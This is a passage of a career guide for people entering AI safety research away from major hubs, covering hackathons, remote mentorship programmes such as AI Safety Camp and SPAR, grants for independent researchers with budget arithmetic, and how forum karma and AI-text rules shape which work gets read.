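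Hackathons may also help the field in ways that career figures don't measure. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026), who organised a sprint on AI and biosecurity, argue that many teams trying different solutions at once can show which problems are easier to make progress on. Apart put the cost of a new hackathon at about $12,500 for at least 300 people, or roughly $42 each. Its follow-up support costs far more per person, at about $1,000 for each Studio participant and $5,000 for each fellow.

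That support depends on donors. In a 2025 appeal, Apart Research warned that its work would stop that June without new money. It survived, but in November it was turning away qualified applicants for lack of funds. Someone who enters a sprint should choose a project that is worth doing even if no invitation follows.

### Volunteering on shared infrastructure

People who would rather build tools than do research can volunteer to work on the websites and directories the field relies on. The nonprofit Alignment Ecosystem Development maintains several of these and looks for software engineers, communicators and generalists. Volunteers can join through its Discord server, by email or by applying, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Help Improve the AI Alignment Ecosystem by Supporting these Projects*. AISafety.com lists the projects and also publishes *AI Safety Events &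 Training*, a weekly newsletter of new events and programmes, many of them useful to people far from a hub.

The hours are flexible, and because the results are public, a volunteer can show an employer a working page or tool. That is good evidence for an engineering or operations job but much weaker evidence for a research post, where employers want to see how someone chooses a question and tests an answer.

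## Doing a first research project with a remote mentor

A research project of a few months gives newcomers something to show employers and lets them find out whether they like the work. AI Safety Camp and SPAR, two of the largest remote mentorship programmes, arrange such projects, each led by a more experienced person. Both programmes are part-time, so participants can keep a job or stay at university.

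### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp runs for three months at the start of each year. Every project begins with a research lead, who submits a plan to the organisers. Leads need some research experience, though it need not be in AI safety. If a proposal arrives early enough, AI Safety Camp helps the lead improve it.

The organisers then publish the accepted projects, and newcomers apply to the ones they like or fill in one general application for all of them. Leads pick their own teams, usually of three to five people. According to AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, everyone should expect to work ten hours a week and join a weekly meeting. The camp requires leads to spend at least ten hours a week on the project, so they work alongside their team.

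The 11th AI Safety Camp, which ran from January to April 2026, had 27 public projects. One team planned to find out when "probes", simple classifiers that monitor AI models for worrying behaviour, stop working. Another planned to simulate a market in permits for large training runs. The camp also listed a new YouTube channel about losing control of AI, and a project to recruit organisers for Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Applications to join a team in the next camp were due by 29 November 2026, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

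### SPAR

SPAR started as a programme for students, run by groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. The nonprofit Kairos took it over in spring 2025 and now accepts professionals as well. Mentors propose the projects, and applicants choose which to apply for. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, with an optional extension.

Mentors can give between two and ten hours a week. SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda* asks mentors for roughly the experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so some are only a few years ahead of the people they supervise. Others are well established. In spring 2026, SPAR had mentors from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities.

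SPAR's number of projects roughly tripled in a year. In the spring 2025 round, more than 160 participants worked on over 45 projects, according to SPAR (2025). That autumn, SPAR offered more than 80 projects and expected to accept over 200 people. The spring 2026 round, from 16 February to 16 May, listed 137 projects. The comparison is inexact because the spring 2025 figure counts projects that teams presented at the end of the round, while the spring 2026 figure counts projects open to applicants.

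Each round ends with a virtual demo day. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) gives the timetable for one with more than 90 projects. Teams presented posters for 90 minutes, followed by an hour of short talks and a career fair. Employers and funders such as METR and Coefficient Giving attended the fair, and its first half hour was only for SPAR participants.

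This gives people far from a hub a rare chance to talk to several employers in one day, though they may have to stay up late. The participants' half hour began at 11:30 a.m. in California, which was 1:00 on Sunday morning in India. A visitor who spent five minutes at each poster would have seen only 18 projects, so it helps if presenters write beforehand to the people they most want to meet.

### Getting a place

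A SPAR applicant's chances depend partly on how many projects they apply for. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives these rates for autumn 2025:

| Projects applied for | Share of applicants who got a place |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

People who sent more applications may have been keener or better prepared, so the number of applications probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Each extra application also seems to add less. If applications succeed or fail independently, these rates work out to a chance of about 9% per application for people who sent one or two, and about 5% for people who sent six to ten. Someone who has found four projects that suit them may do better to spend their remaining time on those four applications than on sending more.

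Competition varies between projects, from 249 applications for the most popular one that autumn to five for the least popular. SPAR marks projects with fewer applications and lets people filter for them. Mentors choose applicants themselves and often want a particular skill, such as fine-tuning models or legal writing, so a strong applicant can lose to an otherwise weaker one who has that skill.

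An estimate cited by cleverhack puts acceptance at 3–10% for selective full-time fellowships and closer to 20% for part-time remote ones. Even so, many people apply for months without success. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg described mostly failed applications to AI safety posts before collecting the projects offered by MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and Pivotal to see which research topics these fellowships favour.

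SPAR's evidence about what happens to participants afterwards is limited. Topaz and colleagues write that ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, have accepted SPAR projects, that TIME has covered some, and that participants have received full-time job offers, but they don't give numbers for any of these. Their statement would be true even if only a few of the hundreds of participants had achieved each outcome.

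SPAR could make the comparison that Thomas-Walters proposed by following the careers of both accepted and rejected applicants. Mentors often have more strong applicants than places, and SPAR tells rejected applicants that the difference between them and those it accepted can be small.

### Arb's evaluation of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has better evidence, from an investigation its organisers paid the research consultancy Arb $10,000 to do. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin published the results in January 2024. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and have friends in its community. Holton carried out the investigation independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the report before it was published.

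Arb looked up 101 people who had taken part in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which were virtual. It found that 21 of them (20.8%) had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting publications from the camp project or follow-up work on it.

Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field and might well have published anyway. Holton excluded them, which left 8 people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

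Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24, about a tenth, replied. Four said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such surveys, so Holton calculated a lower limit. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, it changed the careers of 4 of 249 people, or 1.6%.

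Leech was one of the respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the report presents him as typical of the researchers it produced. His answer did not directly affect the 7.9% figure, which came from the search for publications, but it shows how close the evaluators were to the programme they were judging.

Holton estimated the rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence. He had expected nearly everyone to be heading for AI safety already, and was surprised by how many people seemed to owe their careers to the camp.

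The range of 5–10% is probably too narrow. Eight cases among 101 people are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Holton also had to guess what the eight would have done without the camp, at a time when the field was growing fast and other ways to enter it were appearing. On the other hand, the search missed anyone who went into AI safety without publishing, for example in policy or operations.

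The estimate also may not apply to today's camp. The fourth camp had 32 participants besides the leads, and the ninth had 130. A bigger camp may accept people who are less committed, or reach more people who would otherwise never have started.

### What a new researcher costs

Arb used the rate to estimate what the camp spends for each additional researcher:

cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (participants × share who became researchers because of the camp)

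Holton assumed 100 participants a year, a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 and a rate of 5% to 10%. The cheapest combination is $60,000 ÷ (100 × 10%), or $6,000 per researcher. The most expensive is $300,000 ÷ (100 × 5%), or $60,000. The report's summary gives the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000.

The table below repeats the calculation for every rate that Arb considered. It also includes the $126,000 that AI Safety Camp wanted for the basic costs of its 12th edition, again assuming 100 participants. Figures are rounded.

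| Share who became researchers because of the camp | $60,000 budget | $126,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (survey, lower limit) | $37,000 | $78,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% (the 8 who changed course) | $7,600 | $16,000 | $38,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $12,600 | $30,000 |
| 20.8% (all 21 with a first publication) | $2,900 | $6,100 | $14,400 |

Within Holton's own range, the budget matters most because it varies fivefold, while the rate only doubles. But the organisers know what they will spend. The rate is unknown, and the cost changes thirteenfold between the lowest and highest rates in the table, so better evidence on careers would improve the estimate far more than better financial accounts would.

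Stipends account for most of the difference in cost between a cheap camp and an expensive one. For its 11th edition, AI Safety Camp asked for $70,000 to run 35 projects without stipends, or $300,000 to run 40 projects with them. Including about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, the budget would be roughly $2,600 a project without stipends and $8,000 with them. Judged by cost per new researcher, stipends would be worth the money only if they tripled the number of new researchers per project.

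That seems unlikely, since a team member would get just $1,000 for about 130 hours of work. But some people may be able to take part only if they get a stipend. Someone who would otherwise need a second job might have to turn down an unpaid place, and $1,000 buys much more in Lagos than in London.

The calculation also leaves out participants' unpaid time. A hundred people working ten hours a week for 13 weeks put in 13,000 hours, worth $260,000 at $20 an hour. That is more than twice the basic budget of the 12th edition. A funder can reasonably ignore this time, but people deciding whether to apply should take it into account.

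Holton compared the camp with grants for full-time training, which cost about $53,000 a year, and concluded that the camp cost about the same or less per new researcher, even if every grant produced one. The two are hard to compare because someone who has trained full-time for a year should be able to do more than someone who has spent 130 hours on a group project, and Holton and Yagudin did not measure how good the new researchers were.

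### Criticisms and replies

Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that Arb had counted only people who would never have entered the field otherwise, whereas he values training programmes largely for the time they save. He also thought Arb should have counted the research leads that programmes produce, since he considers good leads the field's main shortage. If he is right, Arb undervalued AI Safety Camp. Several MATS alumni credit the camp or SPAR with teaching them to lead projects, and Holton agreed that this deserved a follow-up study.

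Kidd also pointed out that many people attend several programmes, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. Another reader had gone from the camp to EleutherAI's server and an introductory course, then attended two rounds of MATS and got a research grant. If every programme counts this person as a success, one new researcher is counted several times.

Short projects limit what a team can attempt. Over three months, four people working ten hours a week do about as much as one person working full-time, and they spend part of that time in meetings. A fixed end date also favours predictable work, such as running an existing test on new models, over theory that may lead nowhere for months.

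The organisers reply that a project can continue after the camp if it goes well. The camp can clearly start substantial projects, though it rarely has. AI Safety Camp lists 11 projects from its first nine editions that went on to raise about $1.4 million in grants, more than 40% of which went to a single project on policy for high-risk AI.

The quality of the leads is uneven. A camp organiser replying to Kidd said that the camp sets a much lower bar for its leads than MATS does for its mentors, and that some leads are learning as they go. The camp accepts this because well-known mentors have little time, and a programme that relied on them would have to stay small. It tries to compensate for the leads' inexperience by requiring detailed plans and more of their time. The organiser thought this was working, but Arb did not test it.

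SPAR depends more heavily on mentors, whose time is scarce. A mentor who gives five hours a week spends about 65 hours on a project, nearly two working weeks. SPAR argues that mentors get help with their research and gain practice in managing people. A capable participant working 20 hours a week could easily do enough to make up for the mentor's 65 hours. One who works five hours a week and needs every step explained probably won't, though the mentor may still consider the time well spent if that person goes on to a career in the field.

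Critics also doubt the value of some of the research. One reader of the camp's 2025 appeal passed on someone else's complaint that the camp's scope was far too broad, and asked whether donors could fund technical research without funding advocacy. The organisers answered that dividing the stipends would take a lot of administrative work, and that raising money separately could set participants against each other. AI Safety Camp has since promised to examine the assumptions behind each proposal more rigorously.

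Organisers and funders can also disagree about what counts as success. The camp's organisers consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and are seriously concerned about jobs at its main competitors. Many other programmes would advertise the same jobs as their best results.

Participants may get less encouragement if they meet only online. An early participant who commented on Arb's report said they had mostly gained encouragement, a feeling that they had permission to try, and guessed that this would work twenty times better in person. A remote lead can easily forget to tell people that they are doing well.

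### Choosing a project

Applicants can start with the skills they already have by searching SPAR's list for terms such as "PyTorch", "law" or "economics" to find mentors who need them. A well-known mentor looks good on a CV, but a less famous one may have fewer applicants and more time. SPAR advises people to put their skills and goals ahead of how well known the mentor is.

Applicants should also check whether the team can finish. The natural first step in the 11th camp's project on probes was to train a probe and see how much worse it performs on new data, which would be useful to know even if the team got no further. Another project at the same camp aimed to create the first shared protocol for AI agents to communicate values, with a collection of values, a compact code and a system of symbols. That is a lot for one small team, so an applicant should ask which part the team expects to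 finish by April.

People also benefit from reading the theory behind a project before joining. The camp accepts projects that rest on conflicting views, including the view that nobody can make advanced AI safe. Someone who rejects a project's main assumption will find it hard to stay motivated for three months.

A short call or email exchange with the lead can settle most of what remains:

- How many hours a week will you spend on this, and when do you have exams, deadlines or holidays?
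- What would you cut if we were running three weeks late?
- Who pays for computing power, and do we already have access to the models and data?
- Who will be an author, and what happens to the work if you leave?
- When is the weekly meeting in my time zone?

The plan should already include the lead's hours and each person's role. If the lead can't say what would be cut, the project probably has no fallback. This is a bigger problem for beginners because they usually take longer than planned.

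### Checking progress in week four

By the end of week four, someone working ten hours a week has spent about 40 hours on the project and has about 90 left. That is enough time to fix a bad project or drop it and do something else.

By then, a technical team should have run a small version of its whole experiment, from raw data to a graph, even if the model is tiny and the graph is ugly. A policy team should have a one-page statement of its argument and a list of the evidence it still needs. Each member should be able to explain in two sentences what the team wants to find out and which result would prove it wrong.

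A project is in trouble if the question is still changing every week, or if the lead has missed two of the first four meetings. Another bad sign is that one person is doing nearly all the work while the others wait for instructions. Teams also lose weeks waiting for access to a model or dataset, and should switch to one they can download if access hasn't come through by now. A disappointing first result is much less worrying, because it gives the team something to investigate.

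A member who sees these signs can send the lead a half-page proposal for a smaller project. For the work on probes, the project could cover one model, one kind of behaviour and one new dataset, with a first draft due in week eight. Busy leads are often glad to receive a proposal they can simply approve. If nothing has changed by week six, the member should tell the programme's organisers and either ask to move to another team or leave. Writing up what the team tried and where it got stuck takes a few hours and is worth doing before leaving, because an employer or the next mentor can read it.

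## Getting paid as an independent researcher

Independent researchers can do a part-time project alongside a job, but they need another source of income to work full-time. This is often a grant that covers a few months or a year.

### How a grant to an individual works

BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* pay $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity, and have a typical application process. The application takes about 45 minutes. Applicants send a simple budget, a list of milestones and links to recent work, and explain how their work could help prevent a catastrophe. If an application looks promising, staff may ask a follow-up question, consult an expert or contact a reference. They then interview some applicants about any remaining concerns. A decision takes about two weeks.

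Funders mainly want evidence that the applicant has already started doing the work. BlueDot looks for recent research, writing or organising, or strong work in another field, and doesn't consider it enough for applicants to say they want to enter AI safety. A write-up from a hackathon or a mentored project helps, and the project's lead can act as a reference.

Applicants for Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a two-page CV and any university transcripts. Coefficient may turn down good applicants who could get similar funding elsewhere. BlueDot is less strict about this and only asks what the grant would change, even if that is only an earlier start.

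After approval, the funder and the recipient agree on the amount, the duration and sometimes milestones. People on BlueDot's career grants send brief weekly updates, have regular calls with a staff member and write a short report at the end. If they take a full-time job before the grant ends, they return the unspent money. BlueDot does not employ them, so they have to handle their own taxes and insurance.

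### Wentworth's account and what has changed

John Wentworth left a job in data science in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later, to work on the theory of AI alignment. In 2021 he wrote an enthusiastic account of working as an independent researcher. He expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day, and a decision usually came within a month.

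The day covered only the application. Wentworth advised newcomers to work out what the field's most important problems were and how they would solve them, and to publish their reasoning before they applied. He guessed this would take someone with his background a few months.

He recommended the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) above all other funders. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million. The average grant was about $43,000, but many covered only a few months. Holton and Yagudin estimated from the fund's records that it cost $80,000 to support an independent researcher for a year, compared with $53,000 for someone in training. The fund's managers often offered new recipients about 70% of what they could earn in industry where they planned to work, so researchers in cheap cities could expect less.

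Money was unusually easy to get when Wentworth wrote. Applications to the LTFF rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Donations to the field fell over the same period, and the fund's managers raised their standards so much that 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would no longer have qualified. The median applicant still got a reply in 29 days, though some waited for months.

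The LTFF closed in August 2026. Its outgoing head explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the managers had other work they considered more valuable and that many other funders had appeared since 2017. Grants to individuals had also caused legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund, and the head had gradually become less willing to consider grants that the charity would find hard to handle. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor.

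### Who pays individuals at the end of 2026

That successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals at any time. It started with about $1 million, enough to pay 12 researchers $80,000 each for a year if it funded nothing else. EA Funds has not yet promised a reply time and warned that replies would be slow in the first few months.

BlueDot's Rapid Grants are the quickest source of small sums. They cover up to $20,000 of living costs, experiments, events or travel, and a decision takes five days on average. BlueDot pays the money in one go and asks for a short report within 60 days of finishing the work. People who have taken or taught its courses, or who are active in the field, are more likely to get a grant.

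These grants used to be much smaller. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* reported 77 grants, mostly of a few hundred dollars for computing power. By late November 2026 the programme had made 1,362 grants worth $4.3 million, averaging about $3,200. Most recipients can therefore still finish a project with the money but can't live on it for long.

Coefficient Giving runs a programme that funds study, unpaid internships and time spent changing careers, and aims to reply to applicants within six weeks. BlueDot began helping to assess applications in May 2026. In September, Manifund reported the programme's move to BlueDot, but Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* still listed it alongside another programme with a deadline of 18 December. Applicants should ask who now makes the decision.

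Oliver Habryka, a former LTFF manager, set up a platform that lets several donors share the cost of a grant. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) explains that evaluators rank the projects and each donor decides which evaluators to follow. He expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, which closed on 23 August 2026, with results due two months later. Anyone who applied a day late had to wait five months, until about 23 January 2027. Donors then have up to two months to pay, so a late applicant could wait seven months for the money.

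Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a smaller platform that offered $1 million in the summer of 2026. Individuals could apply without setting up a legal entity, and those who applied by 13 July were due to hear back by 28 July. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* also accepted individuals in 2025, with a deadline every three months.

The Alignment Project, the pooled fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), pays much larger sums, usually £50,000 to £1 million per project according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. In the 2025 round, AISI accepted researchers at universities, start-ups, nonprofits and "independent" teams anywhere in the world. It paid them monthly in arrears, after they reported on their milestones, which is difficult for someone without savings. AISI had planned another round for summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* later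 described a similar programme that year as unlikely.

| Source | Usual sum | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, small grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days |
| BlueDot, career grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks |
| Coefficient Giving, career funding | Depends on the plan | 6 weeks (aim) |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | Not yet promised |
| *Lightcone Commons* | Varies | 2–5 months |
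| Manifund, summer 2026 round | $5,000–$50,000 | About 2 weeks |
| Foresight Institute, 2025 terms | Varies | Up to 8 weeks after a deadline |
| Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million | Closed |

### Acceptance rates and barred countries

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7%, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A general grant programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten had a similar rate, funding 42 of 654 applications, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Neither figure is a good guide to the odds of getting a small career grant. BlueDot publishes the number of grants it has made but not the number of people who applied, so applicants can't work out their chances there.

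Some researchers cannot receive a grant because of where they live, even if a funder likes their work. BlueDot cannot send grants to 23 countries and territories, including India, China and Russia. Habryka has found it nearly impossible to pay people in India or Russia. These limits affect many people who take online courses, including AI Safety Collab's participants in Moscow and Bengaluru. They could start with Coefficient, which accepts applicants from any country. Anyone in doubt would do well to ask about payment before writing a proposal.

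### A twelve-month budget

The budgets below are for a single person without children. They assume monthly living costs of $1,500 in a cheap city and $4,500 in the Bay Area, with health insurance at $100 and $500 respectively. The amounts are illustrative, and applicants should replace them with local prices.

| | Cheap city | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, food and other living costs | $18,000 | $54,000 |
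| Health insurance | $1,200 | $6,000 |
| Computing power and model access | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| One trip to a hub or conference | $3,000 | – |
| Reserve: three months of living costs and insurance | $4,800 | $15,000 |
| Total before tax | $30,000 | $78,000 |
| Tax (20% or 25% of the grant) | $7,500 | $26,000 |
| Grant needed | $37,500 | $104,000 |

Tax applies to the whole grant, so the applicant has to divide the costs by the share left after tax:

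- Cheap city: $30,000 ÷ 0.80 = $37,500
- Bay Area: $78,000 ÷ 0.75 = $104,000

A common mistake is to add 25% to $78,000, which gives $97,500 and leaves the researcher almost $5,000 short.

Tax rules vary by country. In the United States, self-employed people also pay the employer's share of social security tax. A tax lawyer told a researcher in Brazil that an LTFF grant was exempt from income tax there. Swedish recipients report a similar exemption for grants paid as a lump sum. Without tax, the cheap-city budget falls to $30,000. BlueDot doesn't give tax advice, so an hour with a local accountant is worth paying for before agreeing on the amount.

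The reserve is easy to leave out. Without it, the Bay Area researcher would need $84,000, close to the $80,000 estimate for LTFF grants. A typical grant would therefore have left someone in Berkeley almost nothing to live on between grants. If a funder objects to paying for months after the project ends, the applicant can ask for a slightly higher monthly stipend and save part of it.

Even with a reserve, researchers need to apply for the next grant early. If *Lightcone Commons* can take seven months to pay, someone with a twelve-month grant should apply there by the end of month five. They need something to show by then, so it makes sense to plan an early result.

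### One researcher who left and one who found a post

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes how the researcher known as rmoehn gave up after four years of trying to enter the field from Kagoshima, in southern Japan. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. The LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund then both rejected his applications. He had settled on a budget of $5,000 a month, which also had to cover social insurance and savings for periods without funding. He knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him remotely, and he did not want to move, for family reasons.

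AI Safety Camp had accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chosen his research proposal for one of the teams. But he could not find money to live on from March to May, so he missed a good chance to meet people who might have supported his next application.

He blamed his failure only partly on distance. His results had not been strong enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and he knew less about mathematics and machine learning than most newcomers. He had also switched between research areas, and he thought he should have spent his first two years studying. But living in Kagoshima did make it harder to get to know researchers who could vouch for him. He also needed money to produce results and build relationships, and needed both of those to get money.

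Small grants can now break that loop. Three months at $5,000 a month comes to $15,000, which is within BlueDot's limit for a rapid grant, and Japan is not on its list of barred countries. He would still have had to persuade BlueDot, but the answer would probably have come before the camp began.

Bryce Cai's grant worked out much better. He had studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a start-up that made biology software easier to use. Coefficient Giving paid for three to six months of career change, including a week at Constellation in Berkeley. Cai had planned to teach himself through small technical projects, but when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, he took that instead. He built a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins, and SecureBio then hired him full-time.

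Cai thinks he would have made the move without the grant, but several months later. Coefficient chose his story as one of four successes to publish, and he had a stronger record than rmoehn when he applied. The two cases show how much a well-timed grant can help, but not how often such grants lead to a job.

Applicants rejected by one funder may still get a grant elsewhere. Another researcher who didn't want to move kept his job and wrote about his ideas online for about a year before applying to the LTFF. The fund turned him down, but other funders saw his application, and one offered him a grant a few months later. Applicants should let funders share their proposals unless they have a reason to keep them private.

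### Whether to fund independent researchers for years

Many funders would rather pay for a short career change than for years of independent work. Independent researchers have no day-to-day supervision and few colleagues to point out mistakes. Habryka said in 2023 that he suggested stipends 30% below industry pay partly to deter people who saw a grant as a way to avoid supervision. He has also complained that applicants have every reason to oversell themselves and that information about them is scattered.

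Judging technical work is hard even for a specialist funder. When the LTFF gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 for two years of mathematical research on alignment, Habryka had read little of her central work and could not find anyone to explain it simply. He relied on references and on her comments in online discussions. A public record of good comments can therefore partly make up for never having met the funder, which helps people far from a hub, though references still favour people who already know someone.

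Independent researchers also compete with other uses of funders' money. EA Funds argues that the field already has many ways to train people and too few organisations to employ them. A grant that helps someone start an organisation may eventually create several jobs, while a grant to an independent researcher supports one person, who will probably need another grant next year.

Wentworth's main reply was that the field still lacks an agreed way of thinking about its central problems, so it needs people who are not committed to an existing research programme. OpenAI makes a related argument for research outside the large companies. But the projects AISI highlighted from the Alignment Project come from a nonprofit led by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and from professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. These projects are independent of AI companies but backed by institutions, so OpenAI's support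 for such work is only weak evidence that funders should pay people who work alone.

Another grant-funded researcher objected that short grants cause some of the problem. Someone may need a year of study before doing useful research and another year to do it. By then, returning to their old career may be difficult, and they have no guarantee of funding for a third year. People with children or little savings are the least able to take that risk, however good their research might be.

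The strongest argument for funding researchers far from a hub is that they cost less. On the budgets above, one year in the Bay Area costs almost as much as three years in a cheap city. A funder could support three people for a year each and renew only the best, and it would learn more about them than it could from any application. This works only if someone reads what they produce, so the funder should set aside a few days of a specialist's time for each person. It should also announce its renewal decisions at least three months before the money runs out, so that those it turns down have time to find a job.

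## Publishing work so that people read it

An independent researcher with a one-year grant needs readers within months, because the next funder will ask what the first grant produced. Much of the field discusses new work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, has more posts about policy, funding and careers. Some authors get noticed on these forums much more easily than others.

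### How the forums decide what people see

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Posts with more karma stay near the top of the front page longer. Authors collect karma from everything they write, and their own votes count for more as their karma grows. Readers can cast a normal vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down. jimrandomh, one of LessWrong's developers, lists what each vote is worth, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same values.

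| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

If three colleagues with 1,000 karma each strongly upvote a friend's post, it gains 18 points, while a newcomer's post gains 3 from three friends with new accounts. Nobody has to organise this, since people tend to read what their colleagues write.

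*Revisiting the karma system* argues that weighting votes by karma lets a fairly small group decide what everyone sees and encourages groupthink. Its author had written fewer than a dozen posts and could already cast strong votes worth 5 points. One reply in *Vote power should scale with karma* was that weighted votes help keep moderation manageable. They do make it harder to push up a bad post with a few new accounts, but the disadvantages fall mainly on authors whose views or style differ from what the forum has rewarded before.

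Moderators also choose what goes on the front page. The EA Forum puts some posts in a "Personal Blog" category, which readers don't see on the front page unless they change their settings. Most first posts that aren't spam reach the front page, according to EA Forum (2026), although moderators have been moving more low-quality and off-topic posts off it.

LessWrong is stricter with newcomers. A moderator reads each new user's first post or comment before it appears, and according to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the site publishes most of what it rejects, usually with a reason. In 2023 moderators were rejecting about nine comments a day, while two or three from newer users met the standard, which gives a rejection rate for comments of 75% to 82%. Neither forum publishes a rate for first posts.

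AI has since increased the number of submissions. LessWrong's moderators have said they were receiving about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day and spending 5 to 15 minutes a day rejecting them. That is about 25 to 75 seconds per post, so moderators may not carefully read a newcomer's honest work if it resembles these posts.

Only members can publish directly on the Alignment Forum without review. There were about 50 to 100 of them when the forum's *Welcome and FAQ* was written, and they can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Anyone else can submit a post, which appears on LessWrong while the forum takes up to three days to decide whether to accept it. Rejected authors get at least one sentence of explanation, and their posts stay on LessWrong.

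Becoming a member of the Alignment Forum takes much longer. Moderators quoted in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* say they almost never invite people without a long record of alignment work that they consider good. Transformer reports that working in the field professionally isn't enough. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator named three usual routes: writing LessWrong comments that members promote, having a name the moderator recognises from good alignment work, and attending certain events. Someone far from a hub can write comments from home but may have to fly to the events. Few people need to be members, though, because a promoted post reaches the same readers.

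### Rules on text written with AI

In early 2026 LessWrong relaxed its rules on AI text but began to enforce them more strictly. Authors must put AI-written text in a marked block that names the model. This includes AI text that a person has edited and human text that a model has substantially rewritten. Authors can still use AI to find facts, criticise a draft, write code or make light corrections. Software scans each post and rejects any that scores too high for AI text outside the marked blocks, even if the author is well established.

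LessWrong tells first-time authors not to use any AI text. Under the newer rules, a first post consisting largely of blocks marked as AI text will probably fail review.

The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as a statement of what its author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, "I didn't write that sentence" is a useless answer. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the rules treat very different kinds of help the same way. He often dictates a draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style and then edits the result. He worried that readers would assume the text in a marked block was worthless. Moderators replied that the posts he had linked to were fine and that the detector had given them a score of zero. They also offered to check heavily edited drafts before publication, which could help authors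 who dictate or write in a second language.

The EA Forum labels AI text but doesn't ban it. Since July 2026 it has scanned every post with a detector called Pangram and added at most one of three labels, which range from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written". Before that, authors had to declare their AI use. Some declared help that didn't matter, while others posted AI text and claimed to have edited it heavily. Authors can save a draft to see which label it will get, and ask the moderators to change a label they think is wrong. The EA Forum recommends asking a model to point out grammatical mistakes and then correcting them by hand, which should be safe on LessWrong too.

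### Why equal work gets unequal attention

LessWrong published about 507 posts in February 2026, or 18 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take three hours a day, so readers have to decide what to skip before they know how good it is. They decide based on the author's name and employer, and whether someone they know has recommended the post.

A reader can do this sensibly and still miss good work. Suppose a good post is worth an hour of the reader's time and any post takes ten minutes to judge. The reader should then open a post only if it has at least a one-in-six chance of being good (10 ÷ 60). The invented figures below show what happens to two posts of the same quality.

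| | Known author | Unknown author |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such authors' posts that are good | 50% | 5% |
| Expected value of opening the post | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Cost of judging it | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Decision | Read | Skip |

An unknown author's post gets no votes or comments, so the author is still unknown when their next post comes out. Living in a hub helps because people who have met the author have better information than the 5% average and may have seen a private draft.

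Unknown authors can make their posts worth checking by making them quicker to judge. If one in twenty such posts is good and a one-minute summary lets the reader tell which, the reader spends 20 minutes checking all twenty and 10 minutes reading the good one. That is half an hour spent for something worth an hour. A recommendation from someone the reader trusts also helps, because it raises the chance that the post is good.

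Experiments on peer review support the idea that an author's name affects how reviewers judge a paper. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw neither name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's.

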